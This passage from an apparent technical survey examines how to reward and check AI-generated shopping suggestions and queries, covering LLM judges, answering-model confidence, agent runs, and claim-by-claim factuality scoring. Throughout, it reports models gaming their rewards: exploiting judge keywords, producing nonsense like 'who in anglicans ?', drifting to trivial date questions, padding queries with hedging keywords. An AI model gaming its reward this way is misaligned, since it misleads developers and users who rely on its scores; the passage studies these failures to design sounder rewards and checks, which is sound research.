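Most of the improvement is in answerability, which rose by 32.6 points. Information gain rose by 10.4 points and factuality by 3.2. Factuality had little room to rise because only 4.9% of the untrained model's suggestions failed on it. Training cut that share to 1.7%, but Qwen-Flash did equally well with only a prompt.

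Fine-tuning on clicked lists, before any reward for answerability was added, accounts for 20.2 points of the 32.6-point gain in answerability. Qwen-Flash, which scored 85.4 on answerability, wrote those lists, so the small model may have learned to write answerable suggestions by imitating Qwen-Flash, from the shoppers' choice of lists, or from both. Fine-tuning a model on a random sample of Qwen-Flash's lists would separate the two explanations, but the experiments don't include this comparison.

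Some of that gain may have little to do with what the assistant can answer. "What type of product do you want to buy?" fails the answerability rule because it is the assistant's question and would make no sense from a shopper. Small models easily slip into the assistant's role, and the prompt for product recommendations forbids this several times. A model that stops doing it will score much higher on answerability, and fine-tuning is good at teaching this kind of habit. Sun and colleagues don't break down the failures by type, so it is unclear how many of the 32.6 points come from avoiding suggestions that the assistant could not have handled.

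Fine-tuning and GRPO worked much better together than separately. Each raised strict accuracy by about 15 points on its own, and the combination raised it by 40. The difference was clearest in information gain, which barely changed with fine-tuning alone, fell by two points with GRPO alone, and rose by eight with both. Fine-tuning probably gave GRPO more good suggestions to reinforce.

Annotators removed fragments, serious misspellings and messages without a clear intent from the test inputs. Such messages are common in a shop's chat window, and the generation prompt has a special rule for them. The 86.1% therefore applies to shoppers who write clearly.

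### How far to trust the judge

Sun and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human annotations on 500 randomly sampled suggestions and found 90.4% agreement. Whether this is a good result depends on which suggestions were sampled. If they came from the finished system, about nine in ten were sound, so a judge that approved every suggestion would have matched the human annotations about as often.

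*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends two separate numbers. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. If the true share of good suggestions is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

$$\hat p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Suppose both numbers are 0.9. If the true share rises from 50% to 90%, the share measured with the judge rises from 50% to 82%. A judge whose error rates stay the same throughout training therefore understates the improvement, so the gains of QualEQS could be larger than they look.

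As with a click-trained reward model, training makes wrongly approved suggestions more common, so the judge's specificity falls. If specificity falls from 0.9 to 0.4 while the true share stays at 60%, the reported share rises from 58% to 78%. Agreement measured before training cannot detect this. Annotators would have to label suggestions from the final model, including many that the judge rejected, and report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately.

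Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed something similar during training in *Rubric Dropout*. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write long answers to medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

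The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but a constant bias would shift its curve up or down and could not make it fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by dropping a random part of the criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on a shortcut for satisfying any one of them. In the science experiment, dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score that the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. Their method always keeps at least three criteria, and QualEQS has only three, so these would have to be split into smaller ones before any could be dropped.

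Suggestions are much shorter than medical answers and leave less room for padding, so the effect may well be weaker for them, but a policy needs very little text to exploit a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimiser that found which keywords raised a judge's scores and added a fixed preamble full of them to every explanation. This raised the score without adding meaning. In the same project, developers tuned a judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small subset of the data, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

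QualEQS has a second judge, Qwen3-Max, which is stronger than the model that supplied the rewards. But both models come from the Qwen family and apply the same criteria, so if one wrongly accepts a suggestion, there is a good chance the other will too. The teacher, Qwen-Flash, is also a Qwen model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how strongly judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The bias averaged 23.6% when the same model wrote the data and judged the result, 8.9% when the two models were from the same series, and 2.8% when they were from different series within a family.

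Family bias can hardly explain the jump from 36.7% to 86.1%, because the untrained model is also a Qwen model. The bias matters more for comparisons with other companies' models. GPT-4.1 mini reached 70.5% strict accuracy, while the newer GPT-5 mini reached only 55.9%, mainly because its answerability was 63.3%, compared with 84.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The newer model seems unlikely to understand shopping that much less well. The score probably depends heavily on following this shop's particular rules, which QualEQS was trained on and the other models saw only in a prompt.

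An outside team could settle some of this by having another judge score the same suggestions. According to one version of the QualEQS paper, the code, models and test set are public, but the June 2026 revision says they will be released only after an internal review.

### The live test

The live test is the best evidence that the improvement is more than a higher score, because shoppers don't share the judge's errors. The number of different users who chatted with the assistant was 6.81% higher with QualEQS than with a version trained by GRPO. Sun and colleagues also counted all chat interactions, but that number is harder to interpret because it rises when a shopper gets a useless reply and rephrases the question. Counting each user once avoids this problem, but it still gives a conversation that ends in an apology the same weight as one that ends in a purchase.

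The live test had three experimental groups, and the versions with higher strict accuracy also had more chat activity. Sun and colleagues take this as a strong correlation between offline and online results. With three groups, though, two unrelated rankings would agree by chance one time in six. The groups tested versions of a single system, and the better-trained versions tended to improve on all three criteria, so chat activity may have risen because the suggestions were more answerable, or just because they were more specific and interesting.

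### What the judge never sees

Under the answerability rule, the judge checks whether a question belongs in a shopping app. It reads the suggestion and the rules, but it doesn't pass the suggestion to the assistant or look up stock or prices. The headset question in the table of rules passes because shoppers ask such things, but the assistant can answer it only if the product data for that headset mentions noise cancellation. If the seller left that field empty, the model still earns its reward, even though a shopper who clicks the suggestion gets no answer.

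Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much worse judges perform without the source material. They tested answers and summaries, not suggestions, and showed the same judges each output with and without its source. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty outputs a judge flags and the share of sound outputs it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

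In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the retrieved passages did not give the cost. The judge checked this reply three times without the passages and flagged no error. When given the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a price range per square foot. The wording of the reply alone could not have revealed the error. The same is often true of an unanswerable suggestion, since "Does this headset support noise cancellation?" is worded the same whether or not the shop has the data.

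QualEQS should be somewhat less affected by this problem, because a judge can reject many bad suggestions, such as a time machine or a question about the weather, without seeing the catalogue. But training removes these easy cases first, and the information-gain rule pushes the model towards the difficult ones. A request for a Xiaomi router with Wi-Fi 6 under 2,500 PHP scores well because it is so specific, but each added detail makes it more likely that no such product is in stock. A vague question about routers would be safer for the assistant to answer, but the judge rejects it.

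The factuality rule has a similar weakness. The judge classifies details as fictional based on its training data, so it will pass a plausible but wrong specification, such as a wattage that the manufacturer never offered. It may also reject a real phone released after its training data ends. The reward then trains the model to avoid new products, which shoppers often ask about.

Giving the judge catalogue data would help, and a small amount might be enough. In one of their tests, Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source still found 98% of the errors it could find with the whole source. For a suggestion about one headset, that could mean a few lines from its product page. The judge would need the right lines, though, because a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

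A judge may also disregard what it reads. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a supplied reference answer when it conflicts with what they learned in training. The study created these conflicts by swapping in wrong answers, but in a shop they also arise from correct information. For example, a judge might treat a phone's clearance price as an error because it learned the earlier, higher price in training.

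Questions about the shop's own rules are the hardest for a judge that has no access to them. Sun and colleagues divided their results by what the shopper wanted, and questions about the platform remained the weakest of four categories, behind product recommendations, product questions and small talk. A language model can describe roughly what a rice cooker does, but return policies and voucher terms are specific to one company and can change from week to week. More training against the same judge is unlikely to help much, because the judge has no access to the policy either.

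Product data and policies don't cover everything that can go wrong after a click. Many assistants answer in several steps, such as choosing a tool, querying a database and composing a reply, and any step can fail. In *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning*, Spaeh, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that ensuring suggestions are answerable requires understanding this whole workflow, which the language model running it does not. They give the model examples from similar workflows instead. Several members of the QualEQS team have since turned to real retrieval for search queries. In *QueryAgent-R1*, Sun, Zou and colleagues (2026) let the model search four million products and revise its query before a shopper sees it.

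## Testing a suggestion on the system that must answer it

A judge that reads only the suggestion must estimate what the assistant can do. The alternative is to send the suggestion to the assistant, or to the search engine or question-answering model behind it, and compute the reward from the response.

Researchers have mainly used three signals to turn the response into a number. If the right answer is known in advance, the reward can measure how much the response overlaps with it. For example, if the known answer is "30 hours" and the model replies "up to 30 hours", half of the reply's words are in the known answer, and the reply contains all of the known answer's words. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of those two shares, is 0.67. This signal requires a reference answer, which a newly generated suggestion doesn't have.

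The answering model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, can be used as a reward without knowing the correct answer. But a model can be confidently wrong, and one trained only on answerable questions tends to answer unanswerable ones too. With a search engine, the reward can depend on whether the suggested query retrieves items the user wanted, such as products they later clicked. This requires a record of which items were wanted, because search engines return something for almost any query. Even the right product page may not answer a question about the product.

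None of the three tests the premise of a question, so even "Which colours does the 1-peso iPhone 15 come in?" can score well.

### "who in anglicans ?"

Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, tested the overlap signal on questions about Wikipedia passages. Their generator received a passage with an answer marked in it and wrote a matching question. It first learned to imitate human questions and was then trained by reinforcement learning with several rewards. One was the F1 overlap between the marked answer and the answer that QANet, a question-answering model, picked out of the passage. Another was the negative perplexity of the question under a separate language model, intended to keep the questions fluent. A third came from a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a human wrote the question.

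In a passage about the founders of Methodism, the marked answer was "john wesley and charles wesley". After training on the QANet reward alone, the generator wrote "who in anglicans ?" The word "anglicans" appears in brackets right after the two names, and "who" indicates that the answer is a person. Those two cues were apparently enough for QANet to find the answer. With the language-model reward alone, the generator repeated "according to the writings of the church 's founders" in a loop.

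Combining these two rewards removed the most obvious nonsense. The training improved both measures it targeted: QANet's score rose by 2.0 points and perplexity fell by 16.3. Three workers then rated 300 questions from 1 to 5.

| Training | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| QANet and language-model rewards added | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| Discriminator reward added as well | 2.89 | 2.82 |
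| Human-written questions | 4.67 | 4.72 |

Across all rated questions, QANet's score had a correlation of 0.439 with human ratings of relevance, so it accounts for about 19% of their variation. The language-model score had a correlation of 0.355 with ratings of fluency. A low score was a fairly good sign of a bad question, but both good and unintelligible questions received high scores. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high scores, where these scores were least informative.

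Hosking and Riedel therefore proposed generating more questions than needed and using the scores only to rerank them. Reranking limits the damage from a faulty score. If the generator writes a particular nonsense question once in 10,000 attempts, choosing the best of ten candidates selects it at most once in 1,000. Training on the scores has no such limit, because each update makes the nonsense question more likely, and these increases accumulate.

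### Confidence in place of a known answer

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, gave their generator a document without a marked answer, so they had to use confidence. They worked with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Their answering model, SpanBERT, gives every token in the document a probability of being the start of the answer and a probability of being its end. The reward was

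$$r_{\mathrm{ans}} = -\log(1-c+\epsilon), \qquad c=\max_{i\le j}\sqrt{P_{\mathrm{start}}(i)\,P_{\mathrm{end}}(j)}$$

where $c$ is the confidence in the best answer and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents a logarithm of zero. Training favoured questions with a reward above log 2, which corresponds to a confidence of one half. The reward is about 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99, so raising confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 earns as much as raising it from 0 to 0.9. The generator therefore had the most to gain from questions that SpanBERT found extremely easy.

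The relevance reward came from a classifier trained to tell real questions from corrupted ones. Xie and colleagues corrupted questions by pairing them with the wrong document or by replacing a name with another, taken either from the same document or from elsewhere. Human raters judged questions for 200 documents without knowing which model had written each one.

| Reward used in training | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) |
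|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 |
| Fluency | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 |
| Relevance | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 |
| Answerability | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 |
| All three | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 |

Training for answerability reduced the questions' answerability from 0.67 to 0.46, a drop about four times its standard error and so unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the questions with the highest rewards asked for a year. The share of "what year" questions grew from 11.2% to 45.0%, probably because many HotpotQA questions ask about dates and SpanBERT had learned to treat such questions as answerable. "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?" earned a high reward, while a sensible question about which country two New York skyscrapers stand in earned a low one because answering it required inferring that New York is in the United States.

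The relevance reward agreed best with human judgement and was the one that improved the questions on all three ratings. Answerability rose by only 0.03, but raters scored it only for readable questions, and the share of unreadable ones fell from 11.8% to 4.4%. If unreadable questions are counted as unanswerable, answerability rose from roughly 0.59 to 0.67. The classifier mostly penalised names that the document never mentions and statements that contradict it. Suggestions with those faults are often unanswerable too, so a check for names missing from the document could be an easy addition to any answerability reward.

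Xie and colleagues recommend measuring how well a reward correlates with human judgement before training on it. In their data, this check would have exposed the problem early, because the median answerability reward was low both for questions that people considered answerable and for those they didn't.

### Rewriting a question the user has already asked

Confidence worked better in a narrower task. In *Reinforced Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained a model at Amazon to rewrite follow-up questions so that an older question-answering system could handle them without the conversation. For example, the model has to rewrite "What happened after he was fired?" to name the person.

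The experiments compared the signals by using each one alone as the reward. The answering system reached an F1 score of 53.60 with rewrites from supervised training. Rewarding overlap with the known answer raised this to 54.27, and rewarding confidence raised it to 54.61, about the same as the 54.53 for human rewrites. A small change to a question often leaves the answer, and therefore the overlap, unchanged, but it still changes the confidence, which gives training a finer signal. For document search, the reward was BM25, a standard score for matching words between a query and a document. This reward raised a measure of the quality of the top three results from 44.04 to 45.54, still far below the 58.19 for human rewrites.

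Annotators preferred the confidence-trained rewrites to the supervised ones in 121 of 200 cases and preferred the supervised ones in 39. Against human rewrites, the count was 105 to 58. Annotators judged which rewrite had more accurate context and detail from the conversation, and the confidence reward favours detail. For example, where a human wrote "What happened after Aynsley Dunbar was fired?", the confidence-trained model added "by Herbie Herbert in late 1978".

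Extra detail helps only if it is correct. When asked to rewrite a question about the baseball player Red Schoendienst, the model wrote "What position did Don Schoendienst play in the Majors?" The models trained on the experiment's other two rewards, answer overlap and similarity to a human rewrite, also got the name wrong. The answering system was reading a passage about the right player, so it could presumably find his position despite the wrong first name. In a list of suggestions, this question would contain a factual error even though it had passed the answerability test.

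The rewriter could go wrong in fewer ways than the generators of Hosking and Riedel or Xie and colleagues, because it only had to keep the meaning of the user's question and it started from BART, a pretrained language model that could already produce fluent text. A suggestion model also starts from a fluent pretrained model, but no user question determines what it should suggest.

### What stronger answering models change

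The experiments of 2019 and 2020 used answering models that are very weak by current standards. SpanBERT gave exactly the right answer to 70.6% of HotpotQA's development questions. Xie and colleagues expected their reward to become more useful as such models improved. A current model would have no trouble with the two skyscrapers. Policies have also improved. They start out fluent, and the KL penalty discourages strings like "who in anglicans ?" *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) rewards a question writer when a solver does badly, and relies on the penalty to discourage the writer from earning that reward with meaningless strings.

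However, a stronger answering model is also better at guessing what a garbled question means, so a successful answer can be weak evidence that the question is fit to show to a user. Given the passage on Methodism and the question "who in anglicans ?", for example, a current model would probably name the Wesleys.

The drift towards easy questions doesn't depend on the model's strength either. A policy rewarded for successful answers will learn to generate the questions that the system answers most reliably. *D$^2$Evo* (2026), a method for generating reasoning problems, counters this by rewarding problems that the solver gets right only some of the time and by showing the generator real problems of medium difficulty. This doesn't carry over to a shop, where a suggestion is bad if the assistant can answer it only half the time. A rule like QualEQS's information-gain rule would suit a shop better.

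The test also fails if the answering system never declines to answer. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), for example, a dense retrieval system answered four of five questions that had no answer in the document.

### Answerable, but not already answered

A suggestion that the assistant can answer is still useless if the reply above it has just given the answer. Scialom and Staiano (2019), in *Ask to Learn*, built a reward that addresses both conditions. Their generator read one sentence from a paragraph and wrote a question, and a question-answering model then looked for the answer twice:

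$$r = QA_{\mathrm{context}} - QA_{\mathrm{source}}$$

The reward is the model's confidence when it reads the surrounding paragraph minus its confidence when it reads only the source sentence. If the confidence is 0.8 with the paragraph and 0.2 with the sentence alone, the reward is 0.6. If the sentence already contains the answer, both confidences are high and the reward is close to zero. In a shopping assistant, the reply on the screen would serve as the source sentence and the product data as the paragraph.

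On questions derived from SQuAD, a collection of factual questions on Wikipedia articles, reinforcement learning raised the average difference only from −5.7 to 0.1 percentage points, compared with 20.8 for human questions. On data from QuAC, which consists of conversations about Wikipedia articles, both confidences rose, but the one for the source sentence rose more, so the difference the model was trained to increase fell on the test set. Scialom and Staiano suggest that the answering model was part of the problem, because it had been trained only on answerable questions but had to recognise unanswerable ones.

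Three raters judged 50 examples from the SQuAD data on a scale from 1 to 5. With reinforcement learning, relevance rose from 2.54 to 2.65 and soundness fell from 3.21 to 3.09. Differences this small could easily be chance. The trained model generated the question "what is the average rainfall in san diego ?" from a sentence about crowds in San Francisco during Super Bowl week.

The QuAC models also had a catch-all question, "are there any other interesting aspects about this article?", which made up 4.18% of the training questions. When the software searched for the most probable whole question instead of choosing word by word, about 80% of the outputs began with "are". The generators were tiny, so their outputs are weak evidence of what this reward would do now. The subtraction is still appealing because it measures information gain by experiment, whereas QualEQS relies on a judge's opinion.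 An assistant could attempt each suggestion twice, once with only its previous reply and once with all its tools, and the suggestion would earn the reward if only the second attempt succeeded.

### Running the agent on past questions

Such an assistant is usually an agent, a language model that chooses which tools to call and in what order. Spaeh and colleagues ran an agent for business data on thousands of logged questions. GPT-4o then sorted each question into one of three classes, based on the question, the tool calls, their results and the final reply. A question is "answerable" if the agent gave a meaningful answer. It has "no workflow" if no sequence of the available tools could answer it, as when an invoice agent gets a question about orders. It has "no knowledge" if the tools run properly but find no data, for instance because the user entered the year 2042.

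| Agent | Questions | No workflow | No knowledge | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices, without Python | 2,029 | 1,413 | 225 | 391 |
| Invoices, with Python | 2,029 | 1,295 | 246 | 488 |
| Orders | 2,766 | 384 | 1,322 | 1,096 |

The number of failures was high partly because the questions came from the logs of related agents with different tools. The two invoice agents received the same questions, but about a hundred more were answerable for the agent that could run calculations in Python. A judge that saw only the wording of the questions could not have predicted the results for both agents. A judge with a good description of the tools might predict many of the "no workflow" failures, but missing data was a far more common cause for the orders agent, and detecting it requires querying the database.

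Spaeh and colleagues use the labels to choose examples for the prompt rather than as a reward. They replace specific values in each question with placeholders such as "[timespan]". When a question fails, they find similar past questions and show the language model up to five that worked and five that didn't, each with an explanation. The model then writes a new question template and fills it with values that the tools are known to accept. About 500 past questions were enough for the model to suggest answerable ones fairly reliably.

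A simpler version that repeated the most similar question with an "answerable" label did worse, even though the agent had already answered all of those templates, because a question the agent answered once could fail the next time. Spaeh and colleagues reduce this noise by taking a rough majority vote among similar examples. A reward based on a single run would be just as noisy, and GRPO would treat a suggestion that succeeded by luck as a better one. Running each suggestion several times would help, but it would take several times as much compute.

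### QueryAgent-R1: searching before suggesting

Sun, Zou and colleagues included the downstream system in the reinforcement learning of QueryAgent-R1, which writes the single query that a shopping app shows in its empty search bar before the user types anything. The policy is a Qwen model with four billion parameters. It can fetch a summary of the user's last three months of activity and revise its draft after searching the catalogue of four million products.

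The reward compares the result with what the user did next according to the log. Its main part is

$$r_{\mathrm{hit}}=\lambda_q\bigl(\mathbb{1}[q=q^*]+\mathrm{ROUGE}(q,q^*)\bigr)+\lambda_i\bigl(\mathbb{1}[I(q)\cap I^*\neq\emptyset]+\mathrm{ROUGE}(\text{titles})\bigr)$$

where $q$ is the generated query, $q^*$ is the query in the log, $I(q)$ is the set of products that the search returns and $I^*$ is the set that the user clicked. Each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. ROUGE measures word overlap and gives partial credit for near misses, and the two weights $\lambda$ balance queries against products. Suppose the user searched for "wireless earbuds" and clicked a certain pair. The query "bluetooth earbuds" isn't an exact match, but it earns full credit for the product if the search returns that pair.

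On 5,000 test users, joint success rose from 0.025 for the untrained model to 0.117. Joint success requires both an exact match with the logged query and a search result that the user clicked. The ablation adds one component at a time.

| Version | Exact query | Clicked product found | Both | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.032 | 0.102 | 0.021 | 136 ms |
| Product search added | 0.045 | 0.122 | 0.031 | 782 ms |
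| User summary added | 0.099 | 0.172 | 0.064 | 939 ms |
| Reranking of products added | 0.177 | 0.261 | 0.117 | 1,973 ms |

Product search by itself contributed only 0.010 of the 0.096 gain in joint success, compared with 0.033 for the user summary and 0.053 for reranking, in which another model reorders the search results. The order of the additions affects these shares, since search may help more once the policy has information about what the user likes. Reranking can also improve the product column without improving the query, because it changes which products appear first. But exact query matches also rose, so the policy evidently benefited from better search results.

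Joint success mostly measures how well the model predicts the user's next search. Once the query matches exactly, whether the clicked product appears depends on the search engine, and the product appeared in about two thirds of these cases both before and after training. The value of the search test is easier to see in queries that differ from the log but still find a clicked product. Their share (the product column minus the joint successes) rose from 5.9% for the untrained model to 14.4% for the full system.

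In a seven-day test on 1% of live traffic, the click-through rate on queries rose by 2.9% in relative terms over the existing production system, and the rate of resulting orders rose by 3.1%. The paper gives no margins of error. The rise in orders is useful evidence because a misleading query could attract clicks but would be unlikely to increase orders. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the search reward, since the user summary and the new model were introduced at the same time.

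The reward's record of wanted items misses some that the user would have loved but never searched for. Queries for those items earn little, so the policy learns to anticipate searches more than to suggest new ones. Returning a product is also an easier test than answering a question. A search for "noise-cancelling headset" succeeds if the headset appears, but "Does this headset cancel noise on calls?" succeeds only if the headset's data contains the answer.

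The latency in the table is the 99th percentile, so the slowest 1% of requests took at least that long. Nearly two seconds is too slow for a search bar, so the shop computes the queries in advance. It can do this because the queries depend only on past behaviour. A follow-up question depends on a reply that the assistant has just written, so there is much less time to generate it.

### CoRe: one query for several intents

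A live search engine's results can still be a poor measure of the quality of the queries that a policy writes for it. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem from a pilot of a query rewriter at TikTok. When someone searches right after watching a video, CoRe writes a fuller version of the query, which the user doesn't see but the search engine uses as an extra ranking signal.

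The reward comes from the relevance model that ranks videos in the live product. It scores the rewritten query against videos that users clicked, videos they ignored, and five random ones:

$$r_{\mathrm{base}} = \frac{S_{\mathrm{clicked}}^{\,1.1}}{S_{\mathrm{ignored}}}\left(\frac{S_{\mathrm{clicked}}}{S_{\mathrm{random}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

Each $S$ is an average relevance score. A rewrite earns a high reward if it matches the clicked videos closely and the others poorly. The small exponent keeps the easy comparison with random videos from dominating the reward. Wen and colleagues also limit the reward to between 0.05 and 20.

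The policy learned to hedge by adding phrases for several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gives slightly higher scores to texts that share words with the query, and the clicked videos typically covered more intents than the ignored ones. Extra keywords therefore raised the numerator and left the denominator almost unchanged. A similar suggestion in a shop would be "earbuds for running or office calls or children", which finds something for everybody without reflecting any particular understanding of the shopper.

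A length limit hid part of the problem because the relevance model read only the first 30 tokens of each rewrite, as it does in the live product. A rewrite that ran past the limit got the same reward as one that ended there, so the reward did not discourage overlong rewrites. The reward kept improving throughout, but separate monitoring of the average length and the share of rewrites that hit the limit revealed the problem.

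Wen and colleagues responded with a penalty that multiplies the reward by

$$\min(25/L,\,1)^{0.05}\times 0.98^{\,\mathrm{cut}}$$

where $L$ is the length in tokens and "cut" is 1 if the rewrite hit the limit. Even a rewrite cut off at 30 tokens loses only about 3% of its reward. In a comparison on the same week of data, that was enough to shorten the average rewrite from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and reduce the share hitting the limit from 82% to 38%. The average relevance score for clicked videos rose from 0.374 to 0.394, so shorter rewrites didn't cost relevance.

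CoRe has since retrained every week, and a new version goes live only if it beats the old one on three reward measures and stays within bounds on four others, including length. Over five months, 16 of 20 candidates passed. Three of the four rejected ones failed only on the bounds, which suggests that a team should track some output properties that are not in the reward. The reward also changed whenever the relevance model did. After one upgrade, the scores jumped for a week and then settled. The reward for a suggestion model that learns from a live assistant would probably change with the assistant too, and the model would need retraining when the assistant gains a tool or loses access to a database.

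### Checking during training or before display

The same test can serve as a reward during training or as a filter that removes bad suggestions before the user sees them. A filter uses the current state of the shop, so it can drop a question about a router that sold out an hour ago, whereas a trained policy reflects only what tended to work during training. Because the policy doesn't learn from the filter, it also can't adapt to the filter's mistakes.

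Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, found a filter more practical even during training. Their question writer produces difficult search questions for known answers and earns more reward when a solver fails to answer them, so it could score well by writing faulty questions. To prevent this, the solver first attempts each question using the documents the writer found, mixed with some irrelevant ones, and the system discards any question the solver gets wrong. Lu and colleagues had considered making success in this test a second objective for the writer, but training on both objectives was inefficient, and faulty questions left the self-play open to reward hacking.

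The main drawback of a filter is that it can't improve the suggestions. If a share $p$ of candidates passes, showing three suggestions takes $3/p$ candidates on average, which is ten at a pass rate of 30% and 3.3 at 90%. Each candidate requires a full run of the assistant while the user waits, and users will never click most suggestions. The assistant can recover some of that work by storing the answer and showing it immediately if the user clicks.

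Testing suggestions during training avoids making users wait, but it takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 conversations, eight lists for each and three suggestions per list, a single pass requires 240,000 runs of the assistant. The runs also need an isolated copy of the system, because testing "Cancel my last order" on the real one would cancel the order.

It seems sensible to use both training, to raise the pass rate, and a filter before display, to catch what has changed since. But the two should use different checks, because the policy may learn to write bad suggestions that pass the check it was trained on. Suppose 60% of candidates are good, and a check passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. After filtering, 93% of the displayed suggestions are good. If the policy has already trained against the same check and 60% of its bad suggestions now pass, only 69% are good. A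 shop could train on whether its search finds the right product, then check just before display whether the product's data contains the answer.

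## Checking the facts in a text claim by claim

An assistant can respond well to a suggestion whose premise is false, so a good response is weak evidence that the premise is true. A factuality check has to look up the premise itself. Most research on factuality rewards has used long answers, such as biographies and multi-paragraph explanations, rather than suggestions.

The basic method, which breaks a text into single claims and looks each one up, also applies to suggestions. Its best-documented failure, in which a policy earns reward with true statements that nobody asked for, applies too. The gains will probably differ in size, because a long answer can contain fifty claims, while a suggestion presupposes one or two.

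### From text to score

Long answers usually mix true and false claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed information that Wikipedia supports with information that it doesn't. It therefore splits each biography into short claims, each with one piece of information, and checks every claim against Wikipedia. If the text contains $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, its factual precision is $F/T$. For example, if an assistant writes "This headset cancels noise, runs for 30 hours and charges in ten minutes" and the product data confirms only the first two claims, the precision is 2/3.

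Human annotators put ChatGPT's precision at 58.3%, and their work cost about $4 per biography. To avoid that cost, Min and colleagues had a language model judge each claim against passages from Wikipedia. The best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human scores. However, those scores are averages over many biographies, in which wrong approvals and wrong rejections can cancel out. Training uses the score of each text, so the checker must be more reliable for training than for ranking models.

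Human annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant, and the published percentages show that an irrelevant claim lowered the score as much as an unsupported one. But the automatic checker only decides whether Wikipedia supports the claim, so a true but irrelevant claim raises the score.

Biographies consist almost entirely of checkable facts, but most other texts don't. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapts the procedure to texts that also contain opinions and advice. A language model goes through the text one sentence at a time and lists the verifiable claims, using the neighbouring sentences to replace pronouns with names. Each claim becomes a Google query, which returns up to ten results, each with a title and a short snippet. A second model reads these results and labels the claim supported or unsupported.

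The score depends on how finely the extractor divides the text. SAFE, an older extractor, split one statement about a museum into four claims. The first was "Longwood House is a place" and the last was that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. The first claim would be true of any museum, so it raises precision without adding information. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

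Precision can also reward brevity, since an answer with a single correct claim scores 100%. VeriScore therefore combines precision with a form of recall, $\min(F/K, 1)$, where $K$ is the median number of claims in the tested models' answers. The recall term favors answers with more claims. On questions that needed only short answers, the evidence supported 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims and 72.7% of Claude 3 Haiku's, yet Haiku got the higher VeriScore because it made 5.5 claims per answer instead of 3.4. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

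### Unsupported does not mean false

Song and colleagues had annotators label 320 claims using the search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only nine (2.8%). The remaining 42% were undecided, usually because the results didn't mention some part of the claim. VeriScore counts both the undecided and the contradicted claims as unsupported.

Song and colleagues investigated 15 of the undecided claims by hand. Reading a full web page confirmed one, and further searching weakly contradicted another. The other 13 stayed undecided, two of them because they were too vague to check. One claim the checker labelled unsupported was that Japanese people first saw tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. It may well be true, but no snippet mentioned both stuffed tigers and the era.

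A policy trained on these labels therefore learns to prefer claims that a search snippet can confirm. This rules out many fabricated claims, but it also discourages explanations that connect several facts. In a shop, the same bias would disadvantage new or obscure products that few web pages describe.

VeriScore also can't check a suggestion directly, because its instructions tell the extractor to skip suggestions and, in question answering, to take no claims from the question. "Which colours does the 1-peso iPhone 15 come in?" contains no assertion, so it would probably yield no claims. A developer would first need to have a model write out what the question presupposes, such as "The shop sells an iPhone 15 for 1 peso", and then check that statement against the catalogue. Averaging makes little sense with so few claims. A suggestion with one true and one false premise still misleads the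 shopper, so a single false premise should fail it.

### A reward from claim counts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta first posted in 2025, turned VeriScore's counts into a reward for GRPO:

$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\,\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats the reference}]$$

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge finds the policy's answer better than one written by the original model. An output in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

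Suppose the evidence supports 80% of the claims in both a short and a long answer.

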